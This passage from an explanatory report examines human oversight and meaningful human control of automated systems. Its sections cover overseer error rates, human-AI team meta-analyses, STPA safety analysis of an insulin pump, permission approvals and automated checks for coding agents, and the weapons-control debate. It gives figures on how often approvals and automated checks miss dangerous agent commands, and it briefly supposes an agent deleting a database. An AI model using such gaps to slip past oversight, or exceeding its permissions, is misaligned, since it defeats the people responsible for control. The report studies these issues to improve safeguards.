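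which here is 0.7 × 200 ÷ 9,800, or about 1.4 percent. With a worse program that gets 1,000 outputs wrong, the same overseer would cut the errors to 300 + 450 = 750. So the better the program, the more careful its overseer has to be to do any good.

Two changes could improve the result. First, the overseer could override only when nearly certain. Under the standard model, which assumes that right and wrong outputs give bell-shaped distributions of evidence with equal spread, this overseer could at best correct about 48 errors and add about 20. That would leave 172 errors, only slightly better than having no overseer. Second, wrong outputs could be made easier to recognise, for example with a better display. If the overseer still caught 70 percent of errors but wrongly overrode only 0.5 percent of correct outputs, 109 errors would remain. Telling the overseer to be more cautious can achieve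 the first improvement, but the second requires changing the design, the training or the overseer.

The arithmetic gives all errors equal weight, but some often do more harm than others. If a missed haemorrhage does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the original overseer reduces total harm from 2,000 units to 600 + 490 = 1,090. In this example, oversight is worthwhile once a missed error is more than 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful override. Someone has to decide how much worse a missed error is before anyone can say whether the oversight works.

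If a test only plants errors and counts how many the overseer misses, as in AESIA's "forced error" mode, a doctor who rejected every dose would get a perfect score. The test should also include plenty of correct doses and count how many are wrongly rejected. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Telling operators afterwards which errors were planted, as airport scanners do, might reduce this loss of trust.

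### Does adding a person help?

In experiments, whether people deliver the control that a design gives them depends heavily on whether they or the AI are better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

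One of the experiments used the same kind of program, interface and participants for different tasks. Two of its results show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The people who were good at identifying birds seem to have known when to overrule the program, whereas those who were poor at spotting fake reviews did not. Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone when that was people (g = 0.46), and worse when it was AI (g = −0.54). This is a problem for oversight, because organisations often automate a task when the machine does it better.

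Most of those studies predate generative AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although the second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the human checks on their work were small.

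Results varied widely between experiments. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Both 2026 findings are exploratory, since experiments that split up the work may also differ in other ways.

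Oversight has purposes that these averages do not measure. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways it can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. A person may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The negative figures show that people usually do not achieve the third. A nurse who takes over when a program crashes could prevent a lot of harm without improving on its ordinary decisions. But if an overseer makes a working program less accurate, the oversight needs another justification, such as preventing the worst errors or protecting people's rights.

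### Overseers of a biased program

An experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested one such justification, that overseers will prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

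The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups of similar size. One group had no AI. Another had a "generic" program that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The third had a "fair" program that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of program they had and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic one. They followed neither very closely. Even when a program graded one applicant two points higher than another, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The advice still affected the overall results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair program and turned into a preference for men with the generic one. The fair program did not remove bias by nationality.

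Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a program's advice, rather than automation bias. That description fits the individual choices, but advice can shift the overall result even when people often reject it. An auditor who counted overrides would have found many and might have concluded that the oversight was working.

The participants' intentions seem to have been part of the problem. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of them said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. The payment scheme also rewarded participants for picking high performers, so people with an explicit duty to prevent discrimination might do better. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clearer guidelines, continuous monitoring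 of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test any of these measures.

### Measuring control itself

Counting good decisions is not the same as measuring control, since a machine could decide well without anyone controlling it. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have tried to measure meaningful human control more directly. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked ambulance nurses to play a doctor in a simulated pandemic with too few hospital beds. The nurses worked with a program under three divisions of labour. The researchers proposed three measures:

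1. whether people feel in control, according to questionnaires and interviews;
2. whether the team's decisions comply with ethical guidelines;
3. whether the decisions match the person's own moral values.

This first study mainly explored the feeling of control. The nurses felt in control when they quickly saw the consequences of their decisions, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the program's explanations during the task, perhaps because of time pressure, although they said afterwards that the explanations were useful.

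Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) then compared three designs using all three measures, which they call subjective, normative and moral control. In one design the program advised the participant, in another the participant assigned it some of the patients, and in the third it handled every patient under instructions given beforehand. Participants felt more engaged, exercised more control and followed the guidelines more closely in the first two designs, but reported a lower moral burden in the third. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a similar result from a firefighting simulation with 72 participants, in which meaningful human control was higher when the program had less autonomy.

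The measures can therefore detect differences between designs, which most definitions of control do not allow, but it is less clear that they detect control itself. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that a system might comply with guidelines by coincidence. People's feelings are also an uncertain guide, since the Tesla drivers felt safe while their cars did things they did not want. People may also feel least in control when they control a system by setting its limits in advance, even if those limits work well.

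A stricter test, based on the tracking condition, would vary the person's instructions. For example, half the participants could tell the program to put the youngest patients first, and the other half the sickest. If both groups got the same list, their instructions weren't controlling it, even if the list was fair and the participants were satisfied.

NATO researchers have also worked on measuring control. One group, cited by van der Waa and colleagues, defined meaningful human control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system. An experimenter could test both parts by pausing a simulation, asking operators what the system will do next, and timing their response. But a later symposium held by NATO's research organisation, STO, still called for robust ways to evaluate control. Another NATO task group has listed 17 possible ways to ensure control, from design practices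 to training, according to GovConExec.

### Is the design at fault, or the principle?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight. According to Sterz and colleagues, he concluded from the evidence that these policies require oversight that people may be unable to provide, and that this oversight can legitimise flawed systems. A public body might hesitate to let a dubious program decide alone, but adopt it because an official will check the results. If the official can't catch the errors, the oversight requirement has made people worse off by making the program acceptable. Green therefore wanted institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. The EDPS likewise warns against using a human overseer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

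Defenders of oversight can reply that many overseers have been given badly designed jobs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for points the AI had awarded unfairly, or focused on borderline cases, and found this more satisfying.

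In four workshops, the participants then designed paper versions of a better interface. They wanted to know exactly what their job was, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute something that mattered, and discuss cases with colleagues and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these requests with research on job design to produce twelve design considerations, which they expect to apply in other fields. The considerations are useful guidance, and the study shows that the original job was poor, but it did not measure whether overseers with the new interface caught more errors.

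There is stronger evidence for changing who decides what. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the program acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, the person and program together made more accurate decisions when the person was restricted to these sets and so had less freedom to override the program. This suggests that human involvement can be useful and that more power to intervene is not always better.

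Some of the difficulties would remain in almost any design. People cannot watch for rare events indefinitely, they lose skills they don't practise, and a small rate of wrongful overrides can outweigh many corrections when the program is usually right. These findings are evidence against a general rule that a person's presence is a safeguard. Other difficulties, such as a limit of fifteen seconds per answer, a missing manual or a manager who discourages overrides, are faults in particular arrangements that someone can fix. The experiments also concern people who handle individual decisions, so we can learn little from them about human in command in the broad sense, where a hospital board may decide that a program should not be used at all.

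Green's demand for evidence beforehand is reasonable, but meeting it could be expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* by Langer, Lazar and Baum describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and trials with real overseers, which take far more resources. If a program is wrong 2 percent of the time, an overseer has to review about 5,000 outputs to see 100 errors. Planting more errors would shorten the trial but probably make the overseer more alert than on an ordinary shift. One trial would also not be enough, because an overseer who does well in the first week may have stopped looking closely by the end of the year. *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues recommends evaluating oversight repeatedly, including its long-term results.

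## What happens to human control in systems of many interacting parts?

A complex system can be harder to oversee than a single program because the danger may come from how its parts affect each other, and no one may be responsible for watching for that. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off them. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as every parked car does on a moving ferry. The cars, the device and the ferries all worked as intended, but the ferry service had to wait for tow trucks.

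NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors normally also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements didn't mention this. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A tester who checked the software against its requirements would have approved it.

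Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impractical as a system grows. Ten parts make 45 pairs that could interact, and 100 parts make 4,950, not counting larger groups.

### Normal accidents and many hands

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by two properties. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that operators did not plan for and cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack. A university has complex interactions, but its coupling is loose because somebody can move a lecture if the lecturer falls ill. A nuclear plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling. Perrow thought serious accidents in such systems were "normal",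 meaning that they follow from the way the system works, even if they are rare.

When interactions are complex, the people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but when coupling is tight, they need to carry out a prepared procedure at once. It is hard for the same operator to do both. The Boeing 737 MAX crews, for example, had to act immediately on a problem that they first had to diagnose. Perrow also warned that safety devices add new interactions, so redundancy does not always improve control. The pump's backup buzzer, for example, could drain the battery that the pump needs to deliver insulin.

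Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear power, a decision for people in command in the broad sense. His theory is less useful to someone designing a plant or a pump, because it has no measure of how much complexity is too much. Aviation has also become much safer since he wrote, even though its interactions are complex and its coupling is fairly tight.

Complexity also makes it harder to assign responsibility. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a decision when many officials contribute to it. Suppose a phone update silences the insulin pump's alarm. An engineer at the phone company changed how notifications work, the pump company had tested the alarm on last year's phones, the clinic had recommended using the phone, and the patient installed the update. Each made a fairly reasonable decision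 while seeing only a fraction of the system. Several may be slightly to blame, but nobody's share of the blame comes close to matching the harm that results.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. A system of many interacting parts may have no such person, and putting someone in charge would not give them that knowledge. Military targeting also spreads control over many people, but they work under a commander, while the phone company and the pump company have no common boss.

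### Safety as a matter of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an alternative to the usual methods of safety analysis, which typically break a system into components, estimate how often each will fail and combine the results. Those methods work well for many mechanical parts, but software does not wear out at random, and the lander's software did not fail. Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when nothing enforces the constraints on the system, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.

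A controller in this model can be a program, a person, a company or a regulator. It acts on something, gets feedback and has a "process model", its picture of the current state of what it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft lander. The feedback indicated a touchdown while the lander was still in the air, so the computer's process model was wrong, and it gave a command that would have been correct on the ground.

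Missing feedback can mislead people in the same way. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best solution was to change the software, rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

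Leveson and Thomas attribute such problems to flaws in systems engineering, so they are more optimistic than Perrow that engineers can prevent them. Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps: define the losses to prevent, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them.

### The four steps on an insulin pump

**Losses.** Suppose that patients, doctors and the manufacturer agree on two losses: the patient dies or suffers serious injury, or the patient cannot sleep and live normally because of the pump. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions:

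- H-1: the patient receives more insulin than their body needs.
- H-2: the patient receives too little insulin for several hours.
- H-3: the pump repeatedly wakes the patient when there is nothing to do.

A broken sensor is a possible cause of a hazard, so it is not on the list. The team inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the patient must not receive more insulin than their body needs". It also writes constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if the patient has received too much insulin, someone who can help must find out in time. This constraint leaves open whether to use a phone alarm, a buzzer or a call to a relative.

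**Control structure.** The team draws who or what controls the system and what feedback they get. Gaube and colleagues describe most of the roles in their example of automated insulin delivery:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Raise, lower or stop the background insulin | Sensor readings |
| Patient | Enter meals, pause the pump, return to manual mode | Display, alarms and symptoms |
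| Clinic | Change the settings | Pump data, about every three months |
| Manufacturer | Update the software, warn users | Incident reports and uploaded data |
| Regulator | Approve, restrict or withdraw the pump | The manufacturer's reports |

The phone company belongs in the drawing too, because it can silence the alarm. But it gets no feedback about pumps, so the drawing would have an arrow from the company but none to it. *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025) similarly includes certification and regulation in a control structure for health software.

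**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists. The controller may not give it when it is needed, may give it when it is unsafe, may give it too early or too late, or may stop it too soon or continue it too long. The team goes through these for each action, whether the controller is a machine, a person or an organisation:

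| Control action | Not given | Given when unsafe | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program lowers the insulin | Blood sugar is falling | Blood sugar is already high | Only after the patient has fainted | Stays low for hours |
| Patient pauses the pump | The pump is delivering too much | The patient already has too little insulin | Only once the patient is too confused to do it properly | The patient forgets to restart it |
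| Manufacturer warns users about a phone update | The update silences alarms | The update is harmless, and users learn to ignore warnings | After users have installed it | Stops before all users have seen it |

**Causes.** Finally, the team asks why each unsafe action might happen. The program might not lower the insulin because the sensor has lost its Bluetooth connection and the last reading is out of date. It might lower the insulin wrongly because the patient is lying on the sensor, which can make the reading falsely low. The program might give the right command but the insulin might not change, for example because the pump is faulty. The patient might ignore a real alarm after too many false ones. The manufacturer might not warn anyone because it learns about phone updates only when customers complain.

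The team can now write requirements, here with invented numbers:

- If the program has had no valid reading for 15 minutes, it shall return to the background rate that the clinic set and sound an alarm.
- The manufacturer shall test the alarm on every new version of the phone software and warn all users within 24 hours if it fails.
- The clinic shall review a patient's settings within a week of any episode in which the patient needed someone else's help.

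A tester can check the first requirement by disconnecting the sensor, and an auditor can check the other two from records. The team would need medical evidence for the numbers, but no theory of what makes control meaningful.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They teach the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which is also favourable to STPA, calls it labour-intensive and identifies its cost as the main obstacle to using it. STPA also cannot show that a list of causes is complete. Two teams might draw different control structures, and a team that left out the phone company could easily miss the silent alarm.

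### Which losses count

For Leveson and Thomas, a loss can be anything that stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a dissatisfied customer. Managers, regulators or customers may define the losses, and stakeholders can rank them. The method does not determine who counts as a stakeholder or whose ranking prevails. This matters for the pump because more alarms might prevent some injuries but also wake more patients unnecessarily.

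The choice of losses matters even more when the people at risk have little say. Suppose Ofqual had used STPA on its grading algorithm, and the only loss it listed was that grades would lose their value because teachers were too generous. A competent analysis could have produced constraints on the overall number of top grades, and the algorithm might have met them all. The analysis would have covered students who got lower grades because of their school's past results only if somebody had listed unfair individual grades as a loss.

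STPA also assumes that the system should exist. Leveson and Thomas note that an aircraft in flight could arguably lead to a loss, but they do not count flying as a hazard, since otherwise nobody would build aircraft. That is sensible for an aircraft designer, but under human in command, people first have to decide whether they want the system at all.

Stakeholders could list "nobody can fairly answer for a serious harm" as a loss. Engineers could then derive constraints from it, for example that every safety-critical setting must have a named person with the authority to change it. But the idea of treating this as a loss would come from a concept like meaningful human control, not from STPA.

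### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is a program that uses tools to act, for instance by running code, searching files or messaging other agents. One task can involve hundreds of actions, and each may depend on the results of earlier ones.

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) describes two ways for people to control AI systems. In supervisory control, a person plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Tsamados and colleagues think this works badly for AI built on large general-purpose models, because such systems work too fast for a person to follow, behave unpredictably and often cannot recognise their own limits. They prefer human-machine teaming, in which people and machines shift tasks between them as the situation changes. The team needs a shared understanding of the task, good communication,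 commitments that make its members predictable, and conventions developed by working together.

The evidence for teaming was thin when they wrote. They cite a review of 76 studies, most of them conducted in laboratory simulations, and acknowledge that research on teaming has focused more on performance than on control.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from ordinary use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 percent for new users.

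Anthropic infers that people move from approving every step to monitoring the agent and intervening when it matters. This is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures show that people steer the agent, but not whether they stop it before it does damage.

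The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is a little like teaming, and it suggests that agents have become somewhat better at recognising when they need help. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

Later figures cast more doubt on step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high rate could be correct. To test this, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more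 requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

The testers refused only six commands that the automated check would have allowed, so adding a person to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the check blocks harmless ones. Anthropic, which benefits when its agents can work for longer without interruption, made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

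Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. They may have disliked some for reasons unrelated to safety, but a plan is also easier to judge than a single command. A person who sees a request to delete a folder often cannot tell whether it contains the only copy of something. In STPA's terms, the person has a control action but a poor process model. A designer could ask for fewer approvals and place them where people can understand what they are approving.

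In a blog post about the change, software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. If a long task included three such commands and misses were independent, at least one would get through about 30 percent of the time with the automated check, and more than 99 percent of the time with only a person checking. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

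### Teams of agents

Supervision is even harder when agents work in teams. If 20 agents each take an action every ten seconds, and a person needs ten seconds to check each action, keeping up would take 20 people working without a break. They might also miss a danger that comes from a combination of actions, such as one agent tidying up files that another was about to use.

Gaube and colleagues write that real-time oversight of systems with many agents "may be infeasible", and the arithmetic supports this. They suggest that such systems might also need containment, with limits that people set before the agents start work.

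Human involvement already seems to fall as tasks become more complex. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks that customers gave its models, and 67 percent on complex ones. It also found that only 0.8 percent of all actions seemed irreversible, so requiring a person to approve every irreversible action might be practical where requiring approval for every action is not. However, Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and looked at them one at a time, so it could miss a series of reversible actions that together have an irreversible effect.

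Real-time oversight is possible in some systems with many interacting parts. According to Gaube and colleagues, oversight almost never becomes infeasible in air traffic control. Each controller handles one sector of airspace, supervisors can split a busy sector, and many organisations have a basic backup system that is just good enough to land every aircraft. Rules on the distance between aircraft give controllers time to act. Designers of agent teams could copy some of this, for example by giving each agent its own files and limiting how many may work at once, but the teams would lose some of the speed that makes them attractive.

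Engineers have also begun to apply STPA to AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to derive constraints for the most advanced AI systems, including what should happen if a system enters a hazardous state anyway. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) combines STPA with controls on where information may go. The output of one tool often becomes part of the text the agent works from, so it can affect everything the agent does afterwards. An engineer might therefore require an agent that has opened a patient's records to get approval before sending anything outside the hospital. A person could then consider each request properly, because there would be a few a day instead of hundreds.

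*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool that helps with STPA. The controllers include the language model, software that validates its output, a gate that controls what leaves the tool, and an on-call engineer. The analysis produced 29 principles, and the developers tied each one to a specific point in the code that enforces it. This is good evidence that engineers can turn general principles into enforceable rules for a particular tool, but it does not show that the rules make the tool safer.

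### Does broad control exclude anything?

If people cannot approve each action in time, they have to exercise control mostly through design, limits and institutions. Critics can reply that "human control" then excludes nothing, because every machine has a designer, and most have an owner and a regulator. If their decisions are enough, the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg would count as under human control.

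Tsamados and colleagues make a milder version of this criticism. They observe that work on meaningful human control ranges from banning a weapon before anyone uses it to reviewing an attack afterwards, and that this breadth makes it harder to derive regulations and practical guidelines. STAMP is open to the same objection, since Leveson and Thomas count culture, insurance, courts and self-interest among the means of control.

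The critics are right that calling a system "under human control" in this broad sense means very little. But we can check whether somebody controls a particular hazard. The controller must be able to take an action that would prevent the harm, and must get feedback that shows when to take it. The controller also needs enough time, as a driver does when taking over from an automated car. For a controller further away, that includes the time for the feedback to arrive and for the action to take effect.

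Suppose a phone update silences the pump's alarm, and the first patient comes to serious harm ten days later. A clinic that reviews the data every three months does not control this hazard, because it can find the fault too late, whereas a manufacturer that tests the alarm daily, decides within a day and reaches its users in two more days can act in time. Uber's managers had video of their operators but rarely reviewed it, so they had little control over inattention. A regulator that takes six months to withdraw an unsafe agent may prevent harm next year, but it cannot stop the agent from deleting a database this afternoon. To avoid losing the data, someone must already have denied the agent permission to delete the database or made a copy that it cannot reach.

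Understood this way, broad control rules out a lot, and engineers can test for it. But they can test only for hazards that somebody has listed, and the result may differ between hazards. Broad control also does not solve the problem of many hands. Every controller of the pump could meet their own constraints, and a patient could still die from a combination nobody had foreseen. The engineers would add a constraint to prevent a repeat, but the patient's family might still want to know who should answer for the death.

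## What is the general concept good for if it does not fix a design?

Some people think the general concept of human control is for helping people argue about which machines to accept and who should answer for them. When a patient dies, for example, the family may want to know who should answer for the death, and they will not find out from a list of hazards. On this view, it is no failing that the concept leaves the design of the stop button open.

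There are good reasons to accept this view. Most attempts to derive requirements from the concept have needed numbers and priorities from elsewhere, such as medical evidence or a regulator's judgement. People also have to decide whether they want a machine at all before engineers can usefully specify it. Other ethical ideas are also valuable without fixing details. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, compares the phrase to the right to life. States could agree that everyone has this right and leave their disagreements about abortion and capital punishment for later.

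### A phrase that opponents can share

Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute part of the phrase's success among diplomats to its "constructive ambiguity", meaning that it is vague enough for people who disagree to accept. It also let diplomats discuss how much control people should have over weapons without first agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous. The British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand "higher level intent". No such machine exists, so on this definition there was nothing to regulate yet. The US definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it, which arguably includes a landmine.

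Crootof, a legal scholar, describes three imaginary states that all support meaningful human control. State X thinks a person must approve each of a weapon's actions, State Y thinks a person must be able to veto them, and State Z thinks programming the weapon is enough. She suggests this vagueness may be a strength, because international law depends on consent and has to cover technology that nobody has built yet. Similarly, existing law already forbids weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", and states gradually establish what that means through what they do.

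Her own example also shows the drawback, because the rule did not settle a dispute between two sides that both accepted it. Campaigners argued that it already prohibited anti-personnel landmines, while the United States replied that it did not prohibit "smart" mines that switch themselves off.

Something similar has happened with autonomous weapons. In 2019, states endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that consensus went no further. American and Russian diplomats later had the clause on human review of targets removed, and the November 2026 talks ended with "no firm commitment", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States still do not agree on what the shared wording requires, but it has helped to keep them talking for 13 years, and a more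 precise phrase might only have ended the talks sooner.

### A floor under the concept

Crootof wants to use the existing law of war to limit the vagueness of "meaningful human control". That law already requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. She treats these rules as a minimum, and would reject any reading of meaningful human control that increases the risk to soldiers and civilians for the sake of more control.

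Crootof applies this to a 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group. It would require a commander to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack quickly. Many guided missiles would not meet the last requirement because nobody can call them back. A think tank she cites points out that the same is true of a thrown rock. Without those missiles, a commander might have to send a piloted bomber, which puts its crew in danger and may hit less accurately.

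Her floor is useful because it prevents people from pursuing control regardless of the consequences. But it depends on putting safety first. Someone who thinks a machine's attack violates the victim's dignity would not change their mind on learning that such attacks kill fewer people.

The concept also leads people to ask who will be held responsible for harm. Human Rights Watch hoped that a legal duty to keep control would close the responsibility gap, but Crootof thinks it would not. Suppose a well-trained commander launches a well-tested weapon on good information, and it unexpectedly attacks civilians. It is clear who was in control, but nobody acted wilfully, so nobody is guilty under international criminal law. She proposes changing the law rather than the weapon, by creating "war torts", a system of international liability that would compensate the victims.

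### Three words, many questions

The philosopher Scott Robbins has taken the phrase apart word by word. He was not looking for its true meaning. He wanted to list the ways in which people can lose control of a machine, including ways that a team thinking only about the operator would miss. For a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs, his analysis suggests questions like these:

| Word | Question | What the answer might change |
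|---|---|---|
| **Meaningful** | Is this person qualified to judge the output? | Whether the result goes to a dermatologist or straight to the patient |
| | Do they have the time and information to judge it? | Whether the display explains the score |
| | Does the output include a judgement of value? | Whether the program only estimates the risk, or also recommends who deserves treatment |
| **Human** | What can the designer, the operator, the patient and the government each control? | Whether the patient can ask for a second opinion |
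| **Control** | What data trained the program? | Which patients it may examine |
| | What information may it use? | Whether it can see the patient's insurance |
| | Can anyone check its output? | Whether a biopsy follows a positive result |
| | Where should nobody use it? | Whether it is on sale as a phone app |

The question about training data shows how an ethical question can lead to a requirement. Robbins mentions a program for detecting skin cancer. Skin colour was recorded for 2,436 of its training images, and only 10 of those showed darker skin. A doctor who knew this would trust the program less for patients with darker skin, and an engineer could make it display a warning for those patients.

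He also considers people who never operate the machine. When he cycles through a city, he looks drivers in the eye to make sure they have seen him. He cannot do this with an automated car, so he has less control over his own safety. A designer could respond by adding a light that shows when the car has detected a cyclist. A team that asked only what the passenger could do would be unlikely to think of this.

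Robbins regards his list as a first step towards design requirements and leaves open how a team should choose among the questions.

### Control for what?

Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can control AI in various ways, and that nobody can write workable policies without a careful taxonomy of them. In earlier work, she argued that people should first decide what the control is for. She distinguished five purposes:

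1. **Safety and precision**: a person prevents mistakes and harm.
2. **Responsibility and accountability**: someone can answer for a decision or explain it.
3. **Morality and dignity**: a person makes the decisions that a machine never should, such as whether to kill.
4. **Democratic engagement and consent**: the people whom a system affects can understand and challenge it.
5. **Institutional stability**: the public trusts the institution, perhaps only because somebody appears to be in control.

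Suppose a council uses a program to decide claims for housing benefit. On its own, the program gets 2 percent of claims wrong. When officials can change its decisions, the figure rises to 3 percent. If the council wants human control only for accuracy, it should take the officials out of individual decisions. Davidovic thinks that for this purpose, evidence about what works should determine where people are involved, which may sometimes mean leaving them out of the decision itself.

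If the council wants someone to be responsible for a wrongful refusal, it cannot choose a design from error rates alone. Davidovic distinguishes responsibility from explanation. A claimant who wants to know why the council refused her may need only an explanation, which software might provide, but only a person can be held responsible. That person need not be the official who handles the claim, as long as it is clear who is responsible. The council could name a director who approves the program's rules, and give her regular error reports and the power to suspend the program. The engineers would then have to build the reports and the suspension function, but not a screen for reviewing each claim.

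So two councils could both ask for human control and need different systems. Asking a council what purpose human control should serve is a quick way to find out what it wants, although the general concept does not determine which purpose matters more.

Davidovic includes the fifth purpose without endorsing it. Her example is an automated vehicle with a backup person who makes no difference to safety but helps the public trust the vehicle. This is close to the false reassurance that Ben Green warned about. The general concept makes such reassurance easier to give, because listeners can't tell from "a human is in control" which purpose the speaker has in mind.

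### Control before launch

Some versions of the concept do fix part of a design. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee meaningful human control. Wood (2026) calls such versions a "ban in disguise". They would also prohibit defensive weapons such as the ship's gun.

Wood argues that people can control a weapon without supervising it. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to distinguish a tank from a car, but can't distinguish a tank from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or send it into farmland only at night, when the tractors are probably indoors. She sets its area, its time limit and the signals it must detect before it fires. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the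 weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in only the policy loop.

Wood also thinks that a person in the firing loop may have less control than one outside it. A program that recommends targets can lead an officer to approve them without much thought. He calls such a program a "will-offloading" system, because the officer hands over the judgement to it. He calls the anti-tank weapon "will-extending", because the commander has to think the attack through before launch. If he is right, a rule that requires a person to approve each target could favour systems that give people less control.

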